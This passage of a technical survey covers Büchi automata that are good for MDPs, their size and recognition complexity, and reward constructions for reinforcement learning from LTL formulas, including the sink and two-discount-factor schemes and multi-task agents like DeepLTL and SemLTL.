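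The definition quantifies over infinitely many MDPs, so one can't check it directly. Hahn and colleagues instead use simulation, which compares two automata through a game. In each round, the spoiler picks a letter and a transition of automaton B for that letter, and the duplicator answers with a transition of automaton A for the same letter. The duplicator wins if A's run is accepting or B's run is not. A simulates B if the duplicator has a winning strategy. If A simulates B, both automata accept the same words, and B is good for MDPs, then A is good for MDPs too, because a policy can make B's choices in its memory and translate them into choices for A at each step.

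This has two uses. First, many programs for shrinking Büchi automata preserve the property, because the smaller automaton they produce simulates the original. Second, one can build an LDBA from an ordinary translator's automaton and test whether that automaton simulates the LDBA. If it does, the model checker can use the translator's automaton.

Some suitable automata fail the ordinary simulation test. For GF a ∨ GF b, an automaton can wait and then commit to checking either that a recurs or that b recurs. This automaton does not simulate the deterministic automaton for the same formula, because the spoiler can play only a until the duplicator commits and then play whichever letter the duplicator did not choose. But in a finite MDP, the run eventually settles in an end component, and the policy can take into account which letters recur there. Hahn and colleagues therefore define a weaker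 game in which the spoiler must at some point announce that she has reached an accepting end component and reveal something about what will recur. The duplicator can wait for this announcement before committing, much as the 2016 policy waits for a bottom component.

They tested the idea on 1,000 random formulas, which Spot translated into Büchi automata.

| Result | Automata |
|---|---|
| Already deterministic | 315 |
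| Suitable by ordinary simulation | 103 |
| Suitable by the weaker game | 12 |
| No simulation found | 501 |
| No result within ten minutes | 69 |

The tests showed that 430 of the automata were good for MDPs, but only 115 of these had any choices. The 501 failures are inconclusive because the method is incomplete. For the 115, Spot's automata had 15.2 states on average and Owl's LDBAs had 46.4. This gap must come from a few very large LDBAs, because the average ratio of the two sizes was 1.03, slightly in favour of Owl, and Spot's automaton was smaller in only 28 cases.

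Schewe and colleagues proved that one can decide in exponential time whether a Büchi automaton is good for MDPs. They first showed that if an automaton gives a wrong probability on some system, it also gives less than 1 on a system where 1 is correct, so it is enough to check systems whose true probability is 1. Whether a probability is 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, so the algorithm can ignore the exact probabilities and search for a branching structure on which a known good automaton succeeds and the candidate fails.

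They also proved that recognising a suitable automaton is PSPACE-hard, again using a construction that relies on an early guess. The constructed automaton chooses between two branches while it reads the first letter. The first branch requires a special marker as the second letter. The second allows any second letter but checks the rest of the word against a given finite automaton. If the finite automaton accepts every finite word, the policy can always take the second branch. If it rejects some word, there is a system for which the true probability is 3/4 but the product gives 1/2. The constructed automaton is therefore suitable exactly when the finite automaton accepts every finite word, and checking this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Minimisation is also PSPACE-hard, even if the question is only whether two states are enough.

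### How small such automata can be

Automata that are good for MDPs can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones. Schewe and Tang (2023) give an example in *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata*. Their language consists of the words over 0, 1 and a marker in which, infinitely often, a marker comes exactly n letters after a 1. A deterministic Büchi automaton for this language has to remember the last n letters and needs at least $2^n/(n+2)$ states. A good-for-MDPs automaton with n + 2 states can instead guess at some 1 that a marker will come n letters later, and try again if the guess is wrong.

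The advantage disappears if the automaton has only one chance to guess. Suppose it must accept exactly when the n-th letter before the first marker is a 1. A general nondeterministic automaton still needs only n + 2 states, but one that is good for MDPs needs at least $2^n$, because a policy's choices cannot depend on when the marker will come.

Wrong guesses are harmless if all the choices for a letter lead to states that accept the same words. Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2023), in *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism*, call such automata semantically deterministic and prove that every semantically deterministic Büchi automaton is good for MDPs. The converse is false, because the two-state LDBA for FG a is good for MDPs, but semantically deterministic Büchi automata recognise only the languages of deterministic Büchi automata and so cannot express FG a. A jump in an LDBA gives up some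 words, and it is safe only because the policy can wait until those words have probability 0.

In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether the wider class would yield smaller automata efficiently. The 2025 paper by Weinhuber and colleagues, accepted for the AAAI conference in 2026, reports progress. Their reduction takes any automaton that is good for MDPs and proceeds in four steps:

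1. Add the number of the chosen transition to each letter. The choices become part of the input, so the automaton is now deterministic.
2. Reverse the acceptance condition, so that a run is accepting if it takes the marked transitions only finitely often.
3. Minimise the result with a known polynomial-time algorithm for automata of this kind. The smaller automaton may again have choices, but they depend only on the past.
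4. Restore the Büchi condition and let random draws make the remaining choices. Every word of the language is then accepted with probability 1 and every other word with probability 0.

For a formula from a retransmission protocol, this reduced Owl's automaton from 261 states to 21. For a formula with nested U operators, it reduced the automaton from 433 states to 249 in about 28 seconds. For GF(a ∧ XXXXXXXX b), it left Owl's automaton at 256 states.

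Weinhuber and colleagues found a better method for formulas like this last one. It applies to GF φ when φ contains no G and has negations only in front of basic facts. They start from a nondeterministic automaton that recognises the finite patterns fulfilling φ, and let it return to its initial state at any step. Whenever it completes a pattern, it takes an accepting transition and starts over. A wrong guess does no harm because the automaton always gets another chance, and even random choices succeed with probability 1. The automaton is at most single exponential in the length of the formula, whereas the deterministic automaton that the usual translations produce for GF φ can be double exponential. With ten X operators instead of eight, the direct construction needs 11 states, while Owl's automaton has 1,024 even after the reduction.

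## Learning a policy when the probabilities are unknown

The standard procedure requires the transition probabilities of the MDP, which are often unknown, for example when a robot has to work in an unfamiliar building. Reinforcement learning instead finds a policy by trial and error. An agent takes actions, observes the resulting states, receives numerical rewards, and learns to maximise the expected total reward. Model-free methods such as Q-learning estimate the future reward for each state and action without estimating the probabilities.

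Such an agent cannot compute end components, because it doesn't know which transitions are possible. But it can run an automaton for the formula alongside the system, so it always knows the current state of the product. It also needs a reward that is highest for the policies most likely to satisfy the formula.

A reward of 1 for every accepting transition can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose one policy is certain to take an accepting transition once every ten steps, while another has probability 1/2 of taking one at every step and probability 1/2 of never taking any. The first policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, but its expected average reward per step is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second.

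### Rewards from a Rabin condition

Sadigh and colleagues were the first to attempt model-free learning for such formulas, in 2014. They used a deterministic Rabin automaton, picked one of its pairs, and rewarded transitions that should recur positively and those that should stop negatively. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes a grid of four cells on which this method fails whichever pair one picks.

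The formula is (FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b. The agent starts in one corner. The neighbouring cells in its row and column have the good labels g₀ and g₁, one each, and the opposite corner has the forbidden label b. The action *rest* keeps the agent where it is. The action *go* moves it along its row with probability p and along its column with probability 1 − p. An agent that goes once and then rests forever satisfies the formula with probability 1.

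With a reward based on a single pair, the agent receives a reward in only one of the two good cells. Suppose this is the row neighbour, but the agent lands in the column neighbour. To get a reward, it has to leave, which takes it back to the start with probability 1 − p and into the forbidden corner with probability p. Its overall chance of success x satisfies x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). If the reward is in the other cell, the chance is 1/(1 + p). For p = 1/2, both are 2/3.

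LDBAs are attractive for learning because a Büchi condition has no Rabin pairs to choose from, but they still need the right reward. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues credit Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening with the first LDBA-based reward, in 2018, but point out that it too can miss a policy that succeeds with probability 1.

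### A sink that pays

Hahn and colleagues add a sink state to the product. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ. The agent receives a reward only for reaching the sink, so it maximises the probability of doing so.

Under a fixed memoryless policy, a run of the product ends up in a bottom component. If the component contains an accepting transition, the run keeps taking it and reaches the sink with probability 1. If not, the run can no longer reach the sink. The only source of error is the accepting transitions on the way to the bottom component, because one of them may lead to the sink in a run that would have failed. Let a be the probability that the policy produces an accepting run, p(ζ) the probability that it reaches the sink, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the bottom component. Then

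$$a \le p(\zeta) \le a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so a gap δ separates the best value of a from the next best. Once (1 − ζ)f is below δ for all these policies, an inferior policy cannot maximise the probability of reaching the sink. Hahn and colleagues conclude that, for every ζ above some threshold, a policy that maximises this probability also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. If some policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, any ζ strictly between 0 and 1 is sufficient.

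In practice, ζ matters even then. The test model "deferred" offers two options. The first leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a component that has none. The second has no accepting transitions until its final component, where they recur forever. Suppose that a run under the first option takes 20 accepting transitions. It reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, which is about 0.999999 for ζ = 0.5, 0.18 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 for ζ = 0.9999. Q-learning cannot distinguish the first of these values from 1, which is the probability under the second option.

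For each ζ, the agent trained for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. At low values, it estimated the same value for both options and chose between them at random, so it satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. At higher values, this probability jumped to 1. The estimate for the option that always fails reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. But a high ζ makes rewards rare. At 0.9999, a run needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average to reach the sink. The safe threshold for ζ depends on δ and f, which are unknown during learning.

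Hahn and colleagues took their LDBAs from the 2015 work on lazy model checking and cited the 2016 translation as a similar construction. Bozkurt and colleagues build on the 2016 paper more directly. They use its Theorem 3 to show that their product is correct, and translate formulas with Rabinizer 4.

### Two discount factors

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies later rewards by a discount factor for each step. Bozkurt and colleagues use two such factors in place of a sink. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts all later rewards by γ_B. Any other state gives no reward and discounts later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1.

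If γ were 1, a run with b visits to accepting states would earn $(1-\gamma_B)(1+\gamma_B+\dots+\gamma_B^{b-1}) = 1-\gamma_B^b$. This is also the probability of reaching the sink within b accepting transitions when ζ = γ_B, so the two methods would agree. A run with infinitely many visits would earn 1.

Q-learning is run with a γ below 1 because it updates the estimate for each state from the estimates for the next states, and so looks for values that satisfy a system of equations, the Bellman equation. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show with a three-state example that this equation can have more than one solution without discounting. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state that loops forever, and the other to a non-accepting state that loops forever. The value of the accepting state has to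 be 1. For the non-accepting state the equation reduces to V = V, which any number satisfies. If the learner begins with an estimate of 2 there, no update will correct it, and the learner will prefer the wrong action.

Xuan and colleagues prove that the expected reward is the equation's only solution exactly when either γ is below 1, or γ is 1 and all states in bottom components without accepting states have the value 0. An agent in an unknown system can't tell in advance which states those are. Several methods published after Bozkurt and colleagues' method had allowed γ = 1.

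The sink construction has a related problem with ties. If a state has both an accepting loop and a non-accepting one, both actions have value 1, because the agent can postpone the accepting loop without lowering the value. Hahn and colleagues' tool, Mungojerrie, therefore chooses at random among the best actions. With γ below 1, postponing the accepting loop lowers the value, so the tie disappears.

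Discounting itself introduces an error when accepting states are far apart. In a cycle with one accepting state followed by 100 others, the accepting state has a value of 0.91 with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the factors Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments. With 0.99 for both, the value would be only 0.016. Their theorem therefore requires (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) to tend to 0 as both factors approach 1. The value of every policy then converges to its probability of satisfying the formula, and for γ above some threshold, the policy with the highest value also has the highest probability of satisfying it.

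In one of their experiments, a robot had to settle in a cell labelled a or b without ever entering a cell labelled c. After 100,000 episodes, it had learned to avoid a shortcut with a 20 percent risk of entering a forbidden cell. It jumped only after reaching its final cell, much like the policy in the 2016 proof. These are small problems, with 80 states in the product for this experiment and 940 for a second one.

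Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, object that such results usually prove only that suitable parameters exist, or give needlessly strict bounds on them. They derive better bounds and explain how to choose the parameters from knowledge of the environment. They also use the 2016 type of automaton, and they compute the success probability of each learned policy with PRISM instead of inferring it from the rewards.

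### How the automaton affects learning

Superfluous jumps add little work for a model checker, because it works backwards from the accepting components and immediately finds which jumps lead there. A learner has to find a good jump by trial and error. In their 2019 paper on good-for-MDPs automata, Hahn and colleagues identify three features of an automaton that make this harder.

One difficulty is that an LDBA built from a Büchi automaton may have to guess a subset of the reachable states when it jumps, so the number of possible jumps can be exponential. Hahn and colleagues propose "slim" automata, which use a variant of the breakpoint construction to give each state at most two successors for a given letter.

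One test compared an LDBA with a slim automaton on a model called "milk", a counter that falls from 12 to 0 and stays there. The formula involves five conditions of the form FG p, such as "the counter is above 3 forever from some point on". Only the condition that the counter is 0 becomes permanently true, but the others look promising for a while. The LDBA had 7 states and the slim automaton 275, yet with the same learning parameters, the agent learned the optimal policy only with the slim automaton. The number of states, which papers on translations usually use to compare automata, can therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent will learn.

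Premature jumps can also make learning difficult. In the "oddChocolates" model, the agent takes chocolates from five boxes of twelve and must eventually keep the total odd forever. Taking from an empty box changes nothing, so the agent can empty one box, make the total odd, and then keep reaching into the empty box. A three-state LDBA can jump whenever the total is odd, but the run fails if the agent then takes another chocolate. The four-state slim automaton can jump only after two odd totals in a row, and the agent learned reliably with it but not with the three-state one.

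Finally, an LDBA cannot undo a jump. For FG x ∨ GF y, Hahn and colleagues built an automaton by hand that can reverse its choice any number of times. They compared it with an LDBA and a slim automaton on a cart that has to balance a pole. The labels x and y alternate on the left two thirds of the track. The right third always has the label y, but to reach it the cart must cross a barrier, which fails with probability 1/3. A cart that stays on the left encounters y infinitely often without taking this risk. The hand-built automaton and the LDBA had four states each, and the slim one had eight. Hahn and colleagues conclude from the learning curves that the choice of automaton matters, although they averaged only three runs for each.

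### Limits on guarantees

The theorems on sinks and discounting describe the policy that is best for the reward, but not how long an agent needs to find it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin asked when an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of steps that depends only on the size of the MDP and the desired accuracy and confidence. They proved that this is possible only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, such as a ∧ XX b, so it is impossible even for F a and G a.

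For example, an agent's first action might take it into one of two rooms, where it stays for the rest of the episode. In the right room, each step reaches the goal with positive probability q, so F goal holds with probability 1, while in the wrong room the goal is unreachable and the probability is 0. If q is one in a million, an agent that has trained for a thousand steps has almost certainly never seen the goal and can only guess which room is right. The problem gets harder as q shrinks, even though the number of states stays the same.

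The result assumes that the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, and the replies relax this assumption. Fu and Topcu's 2014 method requires the agent to know which transitions are possible, which would settle the question immediately in the example. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi later gave an algorithm whose bound also depends on how quickly a policy makes progress towards satisfying the formula, which takes about 1/q steps in the example. Both results are compatible with the impossibility theorem, because the first requires knowledge that the theorem does not assume and the second has a bound that depends on a quantity the theorem leaves open.

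Other work tries to learn more from the same experience. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, September 2026) combines an LDBA with a probability distribution over possible models of the environment. The agent updates this distribution after every step and plans by tree search. The search assigns a branch the value 0 and stops exploring it as soon as the automaton can no longer accept. Hau and Abate report better results with fewer samples than model-free methods, which get little feedback when a long task gives a reward only at the end.

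### Agents that follow new formulas

All the methods above train an agent for one formula and have to train again for a new one. More recent work trains a single neural network that takes the formula as an input and is meant to handle formulas that were not in its training. LTL2Action (2021) gives the network the formula that remains to be satisfied, which it computes much as af does. It gives a reward when this formula becomes true, so it cannot handle tasks that never end.

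DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate published in 2025, covers all of LTL by using LDBAs. It searches the automaton for paths to an accepting cycle and describes each path as a sequence of letters to reach and letters to avoid. The agent follows the sequence that a second network estimates to be most feasible. The search needs the whole automaton, and in the worst case the number of paths grows factorially with the number of states.

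*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, February 2026) presented SemLTL, which avoids this search. Křetínský is one of the paper's six authors. SemLTL uses LDBAs from the group's unified translation, as implemented in Owl. Each state carries one formula for what remains to be satisfied and, where needed, a second for the current round of a recurring obligation. The network takes as input numbers computed from these formulas, so the program only has to build the states that the agent visits.

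One of these numbers is "trueness", the share of truth assignments that satisfy a formula when each temporal subformula is treated as a variable. F r ∧ FG y has a trueness of 1/4. After a letter containing r, only FG y remains, with a trueness of 1/2, and this increase signals to the network that r is progress. Other numbers indicate which letters will matter later. In a test where the agent had to choose a room before fetching a parcel and then a particular tool, it succeeded only half the time without this information but learned the optimal policy with it. The network also scores the possible jumps and selects either a jump or an action in the environment.

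Abate and colleagues tested SemLTL in a grid of letters and on a simulated robot that moves between coloured zones. In the "global safety" tasks, the agent must reach several targets in order while avoiding the same thing throughout. In the "local safety" tasks, the thing to avoid changes at each stage. The table gives average success rates for some of the tasks that end.

| Tasks | States in the full LDBA | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
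|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, small | 9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.1 |
| Letters, global safety | 1,072 | timed out | 0.91 | 6.8 |
| Robot, small | 9 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.4 |
| Robot, local safety | 83 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 5.1 |
| Robot, global safety | 1,162 | timed out | 0.79 | 6.7 |

"Timed out" means that DeepLTL produced no action within 600 seconds. Where its search was feasible, DeepLTL did as well as SemLTL or slightly better. LTL2Action, which also avoids building the whole automaton, reached only 0.12 on the global safety tasks with letters.

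For tasks that never end, Abate and colleagues counted visits to accepting states. In the main comparison, SemLTL averaged more visits on all of these tasks, but the difference was often smaller than the variation between training runs. More visits do not necessarily mean a higher probability of satisfying the formula, as the example with 0.1 and 0.5 units per step shows. SemLTL trains with one fixed discount factor because its developers found that this gives a better training signal than the schemes with guarantees. The theorems on rewards therefore do not apply to it, and the evidence for it is purely experimental.

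*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) improves DeepLTL in a different way. Its system, StructLTL, still searches the whole LDBA, but describes each step of a path by a short Boolean formula instead of a list of letters. This helps when many facts can hold at once. After training on conjunctions of at most two facts, StructLTL succeeded on 77 to 97 percent of attempts at six tasks with conjunctions of three. DeepLTL succeeded on 70 to 78 percent of attempts at three of these tasks and at most 12 percent at the others. DeepLTL still did better on a few of the ordinary tasks. On one of them, it succeeded on 88 percent of attempts, compared with 80 percent for StructLTL.
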